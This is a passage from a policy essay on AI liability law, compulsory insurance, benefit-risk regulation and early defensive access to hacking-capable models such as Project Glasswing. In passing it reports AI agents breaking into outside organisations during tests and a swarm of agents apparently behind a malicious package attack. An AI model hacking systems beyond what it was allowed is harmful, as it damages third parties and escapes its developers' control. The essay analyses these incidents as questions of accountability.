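The victim also has to show who caused the harm. In May 2026, RubyGems, which distributes software packages to programmers, had to suspend new sign-ups after an attack involving hundreds of packages. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), independent researchers later linked the attack to a swarm of OpenAI's agents, partly because some packages had "oai" in their names. OpenAI said it was investigating. A more careful attacker would leave less evidence. In *Legal Infrastructure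 for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes that governments require AI agents to be registered and identifiable, which would make it easier to find the responsible company. Registration would not help against criminals who run an unregistered open-weight model.

Even when investigators identify the model, several parties may share the blame. Criminals used Model V to attack the hospitals, which had not installed an available fix. Strict liability doesn't settle how much blame the developer bears, because a court must still decide whether the developer contributed enough to the harm to be liable. The Future of Life Institute's model bill tries to simplify one version of the problem by making a developer that publishes a model's weights strictly liable for five years for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from copies or altered versions.

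Large damages for near misses would also give developers a strong reason to hide them. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into hadn't noticed the break-ins until Anthropic told them. A less scrupulous company might have deleted its records if telling them could have cost it $45 billion. A developer could also reduce its expected damages by making near misses harder to detect, without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil's plan therefore needs mandatory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and severe penalties for concealment.

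Money can't undo the worst harms, and a large enough disaster might leave no working court to award it. Weil argues that the threat of earlier payments can prevent such harms, and that this matters more than compensation afterwards. The argument is reasonable when company leaders respond to expected costs. It is weaker for a company that expects to fail unless it beats its competitors, because its leaders may see bankruptcy after a lawsuit as no worse than bankruptcy after losing to them.

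### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry insurance in proportion to the harm their models could do. Suppose that the law requires $200 billion of cover on top of the company's own $100 billion. The precaution from the earlier example now reduces expected payments by

0.001 × $300 billion = $300 million.

The company receives this full benefit only if the insurer recognises that the precaution works and cuts the premium by $200 million. If the insurer can't tell safe developers from dangerous ones and charges them all the same, the precaution still saves the company only $100 million. An insurer that can tell the difference could inspect the company and charge more for weak safeguards. However, insurers usually set prices from past claims, and there are none for an AI catastrophe.

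It is also unclear who would sell such a policy. The United States requires the operator of a nuclear power plant to buy about $500 million of insurance, and after a large accident all operators would contribute to a shared fund. Together these sources provide roughly $16 billion. If an accident cost more than that, Congress would have to decide who paid. Nuclear power therefore relies on safety regulation to guard against the largest accidents, even though its insurers have had decades to study the risk.

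Insurers have so far been cautious about much smaller AI risks. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from some business policies. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording, also produced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. These exclusions mostly affect ordinary businesses that use AI. The *Financial Times* had also reported in October 2025 that two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits because they could not get enough cover.

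If a law required $200 billion of cover and nobody sold that much, the law would in effect ban frontier development. Some supporters might welcome that, but legislators should then debate a ban openly. They could instead start with a sum that insurers can provide and raise it over time, or have the government sell the rest of the cover. The government would then have to set the premium under the same uncertainty about risk that a private insurer faces.

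### Courts and liability law in Europe and the United States

The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused a system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

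Europe still has a new product liability directive, which applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects even if they were careful. If a manufacturer refuses a court's order to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. Only individuals can claim, so a patient whose treatment failed because of the Model V attack might have a case, but the hospital would have to rely on national law.

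In the United States, victims can already sue under state law, and some judges have been willing to treat AI as a product. The best-known case concerns a Character.AI chatbot that allegedly contributed to a teenager's suicide. The court let a product liability claim against the company go ahead, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. The family and the company agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective. Such cases are easier to prove than cases over an attack on a power grid, because they involve one user, one company and a saved record of the conversation.

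### The liability bills of 2025 and 2026

Several American bills would give victims a firmer basis for suing. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products under federal law (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). The act would allow claims that include defective design, failure to warn and breach of an express promise (Leake & Andersson, *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*).

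Two of the bill's provisions address the difficulty of proving a defect. According to a copy on Congress.wiki, a victim doesn't have to identify a safer design if the actual one was "manifestly unreasonable". A court may also infer that a product was defective if the accident was the kind that defects ordinarily cause. That inference is natural when a bottle explodes, because people have long experience of bottles. It helps much less with a new kind of failure in an AI agent, because nobody yet knows what ordinarily causes such failures.

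The act would apply to any lawsuit that begins after it becomes law, even if the harm came earlier, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee. It could help victims of the 2026 breaches, although it would come too late to deter those breaches. The summary also describes a requirement for foreign developers to name an agent in the United States who can receive a lawsuit. This would make it easier to sue a foreign company, but not to collect money from one with no American assets.

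Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026, the Trump America AI Act, would go further by letting people sue developers for negligence, strict liability or breach of warranty. The harms covered include financial loss and psychological anguish, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026).

After the breaches of 2026, legislators turned to hacking by AI agents, which existing criminal law handles badly. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that it is hard to hold anyone responsible for an agent's hacking when no human intended it (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). Hawley argued at the hearing that companies would pay more attention to how they train agents if they knew they would be liable for the damage. This put him at odds with much of his own party and the White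 House (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*).

The next day he and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. A developer that knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to adopt reasonable safeguards. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* adds that anyone who knowingly runs an agent that "recklessly" causes damage would also be liable. Recklessness normally describes a person's state of mind, so courts would have to decide whether the word refers to the agent or to the person running it.

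The standard for developers is close to negligence. OpenAI and Anthropic both knew that their models could hack, because they were testing that ability. A case against either would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. Anthropic could argue that it believed the tests had no internet connection, and a prosecutor could reply that a careful company would have checked. OpenAI had alarms, but its staff misread them.

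Murphy said that heads of large AI companies would have to develop responsibly or "face prison time". The threat of prison could partly solve the problem of companies that can't pay, because it doesn't depend on a company's assets. It could also make executives reluctant to put anything in writing about a model's hacking ability.

On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan released a separate discussion draft, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them. This matters because most victims of the 2026 breaches were not customers of the companies whose models attacked them. Hugging Face, for example, had not agreed in any contract to accept the risk of OpenAI's tests.

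| Proposal | Basis of liability | Harm covered |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (2025) | Mainly product defects | Harm from AI systems generally |
| Blackburn's draft (March 2026) | Negligence, strict liability or warranty | Harm from AI systems generally |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill (July 2026) | Strict liability | Catastrophes only |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (October 2026) | Lack of reasonable safeguards, for developers | Hacking by agents |
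| CLAIM Act draft (October 2026) | A new right to sue developers | Harm from agents to third parties |

None of these had become law by mid-November 2026. Crowell & Moring then listed the two October proposals among the cybersecurity measures that the next Congress might take up. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

### Contracts and immunity

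Developers can pass some of the cost of liability to their customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. A hospital that never signed those terms could still sue the provider. But if the customer had promised to cover such claims, the customer would pay, and the provider would lose much of its reason to be careful. A small customer is also less likely than the provider to have the money. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute would cancel contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability to other businesses, and Blackburn's draft would limit them.

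Other proposals would reduce developers' liability. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes ordinary liability as a stick and immunity as a carrot that governments can offer in exchange for audits and disclosure. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* would make the exchange voluntary. A developer could submit to a government-approved private body that certifies it has met a heightened standard of care. In return, victims could not sue it over harm from customers' misuse of its models, though claims under civil rights and consumer protection laws would remain.

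This could bring developers under supervision without a new licensing law, and it would give them more certainty than leaving a jury to decide what was reasonable. It would also remove the threat of lawsuits against the developer in cases like Model V, where criminals misused a model that the developer had sold them. The hospitals could then sue only the criminals, whom they might never find, and perhaps the software supplier. The hospitals' protection against future attacks would depend heavily on how demanding the private body was, and developers could choose among several.

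## Can regulation be aimed at benefits as well as harms?

A court deciding who pays for the break-in at the hospitals has no reason to consider the hospitals that Model V helped to protect. Most frontier AI laws also leave out such benefits. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to identify and manage catastrophic risks, but these duties don't account for a model's benefits to medicine or software repair. Such a law can help to determine which of two models is more dangerous, but not whether either danger is worth accepting, because a model that nobody uses would always do best when only harms are counted.

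### Weighing benefit against risk

Drug regulators have to weigh benefits against harms. The FDA approves chemotherapy drugs that can damage the heart and leave patients open to infection, because untreated cancer is usually worse. It would reject a cold remedy with the same side effects. The agency considers how serious the condition is, how well existing treatments work, what the trials show, and whether restrictions could reduce the harm. In 1998 it even approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, with strict controls to keep it from pregnant women.

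Among the frontier bills, the FRONTIER Act comes closest to this with its test of benefits against catastrophic risk. But a drug regulator also compares a drug with the alternatives, including a narrower use of the same drug. Suppose that Model V's developer has three options, with these invented figures:

| Option | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell to everyone now | $10 billion | $6 billion | $4 billion |
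| Defenders first, everyone else after three months | $9 billion | $2 billion | $7 billion |
| Never sell | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Selling the model to everyone immediately would do more good than harm. Giving it to defenders first is still better, because the delay costs $1 billion in benefits but prevents $4 billion in harm. A regulator that counted only harm would prefer that the model never be sold.

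Real figures would be much less reliable, because a frontier model's benefits depend on what millions of users do with it, whereas a drug trial measures one treatment for one condition in a defined group of patients. The developer would probably supply the estimate and want it to be high. A benefit test is therefore more practical for a specific decision, such as whether to let hospital software suppliers use Model V early, than for the model as a whole.

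Other proposals would try to bring benefits about as well as count them.

| Proposal | Who would have to act | A possible measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Develop protective technology first | Research funders, and developers who control the timing of releases | How long a defence is in place before the attack it guards against |
| Favour specialised tools over autonomous general systems | Developers of the general systems, who would face heavier duties | How many valuable tasks the tools do as well |
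| Give defenders early access | Developers, perhaps with government help | Flaws repaired before attackers gain the same ability |
| Promise to buy socially valuable AI | Governments and foundations | Results per dollar spent |
| Share exceptional profits | AI companies that become extremely profitable | Money paid out, and what it achieves |
| Steer innovation towards helping workers | Governments, through taxes and research funding | Wages and demand for labour |

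### Developing defences before threats

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2002 that societies should try to influence the order in which technologies arrive, an idea known as differential technological development. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues turned it into a policy principle in a 2022 paper, *Differential Technology Development*. They propose delaying technologies that increase risk and speeding up those that reduce it by making a dangerous technology safer, defending against it or replacing it. For example, a vaccine defends against a virus, and solar power replaces coal.

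The principle doesn't require anyone to stop a technology permanently. If a government expects AI to make it easier to design a pathogen in five years, it can fund better air filters and faster vaccine production now, and ask developers to hold back the riskiest biological abilities until these defences are ready. The order matters because those abilities could cause a disaster if they arrived before the defences.

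Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a related idea in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He calls it d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential and "acc" is short for acceleration. He wants to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as secure software and protection against airborne disease. He also wants them to work without a central authority, because he fears that a government or company with enough power to protect everyone could use it to control them.

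It can be hard to tell in advance which technologies will reduce risk. Safety researchers helped develop post-training on human ratings, partly to make models do what people want. The method also made chatbots much more useful, which helped start the commercial race that worries many of the same researchers. A funder would have to consider how a safety method might also speed up AI development.

Aguirre, who proposed the compute caps, would favour substitutes for the systems that concern him most, which combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Developers of those systems would need licences and face strict liability, while systems that lack at least one of the three qualities would get lighter treatment. He expects specialised or closely supervised tools to provide most of what people want from AI, and AlphaFold, the protein model, is good evidence that a narrow system can be extremely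 valuable.

Software security is evidence, at least for now, against discouraging general-purpose AI systems. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to defenders in 2026, was a general-purpose model, and it outperformed earlier tools partly because it could read unfamiliar code and work through a long task alone. A rule that discouraged general systems might have delayed the defence as well as the threat.

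### What defenders did with a head start

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, giving Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. No law required this. The project is the largest test so far of whether it works to give defenders a new capability first.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that its partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. These early figures come from Anthropic and its partners, who have published few details because describing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers.

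Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and which volunteers often maintain. The model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 91 per cent were real, though only 62 per cent were as serious as the model had rated them. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers. They had repaired 75, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

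At the time, Anthropic expected many more fixes, because most of the flaws were still within the 90 days the industry usually allows before publication. But by 2 November its public ledger listed only 217 fixes of any severity, against 37,966 possible flaws. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software vulnerabilities, calculates in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes since early September, and calls this a "staggering failure".

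That judgement is too harsh for the project as a whole, because the ledger seems to cover only Anthropic's open-source scan and leaves out repairs that partners made to their own code. It probably misses some open-source repairs too. VulnCheck itself traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. VulnCheck also sees little danger in these flaws, because attackers are known to have exploited only two of them. But a defensive project is supposed to find flaws before attackers use them, so a low number doesn't show that the work was pointless.

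The backlog is still a serious problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that maintainers had been told about 4,866 flaws in the ledger that had no recorded fix, excluding duplicates and withdrawn flaws. At 15 fixes every eight weeks, repairing them would take about 50 years. Even if the true rate were ten times higher, it would take about five years.

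Checking reports is also slow. By October, Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws by hand, so it began letting maintainers request scans and check the results themselves. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports by early November. He rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and rated the other six low in severity. Other projects may have had better results, but curl's experience shows that an unchecked warning can take up a volunteer's time without making anyone safer.

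The security expert Bruce Schneier is more sceptical still. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and objects that Anthropic asks people to trust figures they can't check. Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute give the company some support. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks, although attacking a simulated network isn't quite the same skill as finding flaws in code.

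Defenders need to fix flaws quickly because their head start is short. Suppose a hospital software supplier takes one week to find a flaw, two weeks to write a fix and ten weeks to get it installed everywhere, a total of 13 weeks. Glasswing's first partners had nine weeks before Anthropic released Fable 5, and the organisations that joined on 2 June had one week. Fable 5 had strong hacking abilities behind its safeguards. Publishing a fix can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. Hospitals that install the fix late may then be in more danger than before it was published.

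### Who was left out

Anthropic chose the first partners itself. They included Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, while European authorities had almost no insight into the system in April, according to The Decoder. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the American agency that protects civilian infrastructure, had no access. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency was using the model at the time, and that CISA had lost more than a third of its staff. In remarks published by GARP, an association of risk managers, a Federal Reserve vice chair acknowledged that banks of all sizes had told American regulators they were worried about access.

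In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It also planned to admit the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration access, since a rural hospital benefits when the maker of its software repairs a flaw. But the hospital still has to install the repair and set up its own network safely. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the best tools, but in June it had only about 200 partners.

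In IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings*, Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said it was an open question how much organisations with fewer resources would benefit. She also asked whether AI companies should decide who joins such partnerships and on what terms. Glasswing fits Buterin's idea of strengthening defence, but it concentrates a powerful ability in a company and its chosen partners, which he wanted to avoid.

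OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, is larger. In May, members of its predecessor included JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and several of the biggest security companies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches 'Daybreak' to Help Build Secure By Design Software*. By September, Daybreak had 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces. OpenAI then promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for defenders with little money, starting in the United States with groups such as water utilities, local governments and community banks. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) notes that such organisations have long lacked the budget, staff and time to defend themselves.

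OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) acknowledges that access is useful only with training, and describes a pilot for public bodies and water systems. It doesn't say how many flaws Daybreak's users have repaired. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak*, OpenAI also hasn't said how many defenders the pilot will include. The $1 billion subsidy consists largely of OpenAI's own products. If the company values them at list price, the subsidy costs it less than $1 billion and may win it long-term customers. That is a reason to judge the programme by the flaws repaired instead of the dollars promised, though not a reason to refuse the help.

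The executive order of 2 June brought the American government into these choices. It directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools and to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate repairs. CISA, which had been left out in April, received much of this work. But the order set no criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who would get early access, as Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) points out. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* warns that being chosen could give a company a commercial advantage over rivals that have to wait.

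According to Tom's Hardware, an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried that the government could use its role in choosing partners against companies it disliked. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic makes the worry reasonable. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that officials finished the voluntary framework in August but didn't publish it. It was still secret in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework would even prevent developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Officials may need to hide how they test a model's hacking ability, but they could publish the criteria for choosing partners without helping attackers.

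### Paying for results

Glasswing suggests that public money could do more good paying for repairs than for more searches. A government could make a purchase commitment, promising to pay for a result that meets a set standard, whoever delivers it. In 2009 five countries and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease in poor countries. Companies received the subsidy only for vaccines they delivered. Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder estimated in 2020 that these vaccines had reached more than 150 million children and saved about 700,000 lives. Companies had nearly finished developing the first vaccines by 2009, so the promise probably did more to expand production than to encourage research.

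DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a similar public experiment in software security, a contest for systems that automatically find and repair flaws. In the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. DARPA could measure success easily because it knew where the flaws were. It gave the winning team $4 million and had finalists release their systems for anyone to use.

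A government could likewise pay open-source maintainers for each serious flaw they repair, once an independent tester has confirmed the repair. At a hypothetical $5,000 each, repairing the 4,866 reported flaws would cost about $24 million, less than 3 per cent of OpenAI's pledge. The payment would have to depend on severity, or people would concentrate on easy flaws. The scheme would also need checks to stop people from planting flaws and being paid to fix them.

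Purchase commitments work less well when the buyer can't define success. A health ministry could promise to buy an AI tool that detects a particular cancer earlier than doctors do. It would be much harder to write a contract for a tool that "improves science", and a vague contract could reward whichever company was best at describing its product.

### Exceptional profits and workers' wages

Some benefits may arrive without help from governments but go to very few people. In a 2020 report, *The Windfall Clause*, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise to donate part of any profits so large that they amount to a noticeable share of the world economy. The promise would be legally binding but cost almost nothing today, which should make it easier for companies to sign before they know which of them will earn such profits.

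In one illustrative schedule, a company pays nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent on profits between there and 1 per cent of world output, and 20 per cent on the next part, up to 10 per cent. If world output is $100 trillion, a company with $2 trillion in yearly profit would owe

0.01 × $900 billion + 0.2 × $1 trillion = $209 billion.

A company with $100 billion in profit would owe nothing under the clause. The clause is therefore insurance against an extreme concentration of wealth, and would do little for people who lose their jobs before any company's profits are large enough to trigger it. It would also need rules to stop companies from moving profits to affiliates that hadn't signed, and a trustworthy body to distribute the money.

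No leading developer is known to have signed a Windfall Clause. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns, at first at 100 times their money, with the excess going to its non-profit parent, but it removed the cap when it restructured in 2025. The parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has pledged $1 billion in grants, partly to help with job losses from AI (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion*). That sum is fixed, so it won't grow automatically with profits. A government could secure a more dependable share by taxing very large profits, but a national tax would mainly benefit that nation's citizens, while the Windfall Clause could benefit people anywhere.

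The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz would act earlier, by influencing which technologies companies develop. Their paper *Steering Technological Progress*, first circulated in 2020, examines when a society should favour innovations that increase demand for workers, even if other innovations would produce more. For example, a hypothetical hospital software company could either automate nurses' paperwork and part of their clinical work, or build a tool that helps each nurse treat more patients.

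| Project | Owners' gain | Nurses' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automate the work | $12 million | −$4 million | $8 million |
| Assist the nurses | $3 million | $3 million | $6 million |

If the government can transfer money without waste, automation is the better choice. The government can take $7 million from the owners, which leaves them with $5 million and gives the nurses the same $3 million gain as the other project. But if each dollar that reaches the nurses costs the owners $1.50, the transfer costs $10.5 million and leaves the owners with only $1.5 million. Both groups would then do at least as well with the tool that assists nurses. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore find that steering is more valuable where social safety nets work badly. They also find that steering becomes less valuable if AI eventually makes most labour worth very little, and that governments should then rely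 more on redistribution.

Governments could start by removing the tax bias towards automation. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at more than 25 per cent but software and equipment at only about 5 per cent, which gives companies a reason to automate even when a worker would do the job more cheaply. Governments could change those rates without having to decide whether a particular AI tool replaces nurses or helps them, which is useful because the same tool often does both.

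### Can governments choose well?

Critics object that governments are bad at picking technologies, because officials spend other people's money and companies lobby for it. In 2009 the US Department of Energy guaranteed a $535 million loan to Solyndra, a solar company that went bankrupt two years later. But the same department also lent $465 million to Tesla, which repaid it early. A public programme that never fails is probably funding things that investors would have paid for anyway. Purchase commitments reduce the risk of losing money on failed companies, because the government pays only for what is delivered, but officials can still choose the wrong goal.

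People also disagree about what counts as a benefit. An employer may welcome an AI system that replaces half its staff, but the staff will not. Governments can act on the few goals that nearly everyone shares, such as fewer hospital break-ins or protection against pandemics, without settling all such disputes. Steering innovation towards technologies that help workers is more contentious, because some groups would lose from it and the evidence about which technologies do help workers is weaker. Those are reasons to leave the choice to elected legislators and to review it regularly.

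Dual-use research is a harder problem, since the same knowledge can heal or harm. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues described how they had changed a model for designing medicines so that it favoured toxic molecules. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. A funder could not safely have classed that model as beneficial. Sorting research by topic therefore works only at the extremes, as with air filters and software repairs, which are difficult to use in an attack. For research in between, a government can control who gets access and when, as Glasswing did with Mythos Preview.

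Aiming at benefits also expands the scope of regulation, because safety duties can apply to a few developers while a labour policy affects nearly every employer. If one law covered both, a dispute over wages could delay rules on model theft, and an agency with few AI experts might assign them to work on subsidies. It seems better to keep mandatory safety duties narrow and pursue wider benefits through taxes and public spending, which legislatures already decide and which don't require every company to file a safety plan.

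### The cost of delay

Delaying a useful technology does harm too, though the people it harms are harder to identify. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell argued that practolol, a heart drug then used in Britain, could save about 10,000 American lives a year. Its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975, after it seriously damaged some patients' eyes. Safer drugs of the same type later saved many lives, so American patients lost something by waiting, even though caution about practolol itself was justified.

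For AI, let b be the yearly benefit of a model, t the length of the delay in years, L the loss from a catastrophe and d the amount by which the delay reduces its probability. Ignoring any other effects, the delay is worthwhile if

d × L > b × t.

If a model would bring $100 billion in benefits a year and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, delaying the model by a year is worthwhile only if it reduces the probability of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. For a three-month delay, the threshold is a quarter of a point.

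Bostrom applies similar reasoning to superintelligence in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). About 60 million people die each year, and he thinks such a system might prevent many of those deaths. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and concludes that people alive today might rationally accept even a high chance of catastrophe. This conclusion depends on counting only those people. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argued that if all possible future lives count, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. Even in the later paper, he often favours moving quickly until the system is nearly ready and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

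Neither calculation measures how much risk a particular delay removes, which depends on what people do with the time. In software security, waiting can itself be dangerous. Anthropic expected in June that many other developers would have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. A hospital that gets no help during those months loses the benefit and still faces the attack. The delay protects it only if someone repairs its software and the hospital installs the repair before those other models arrive.
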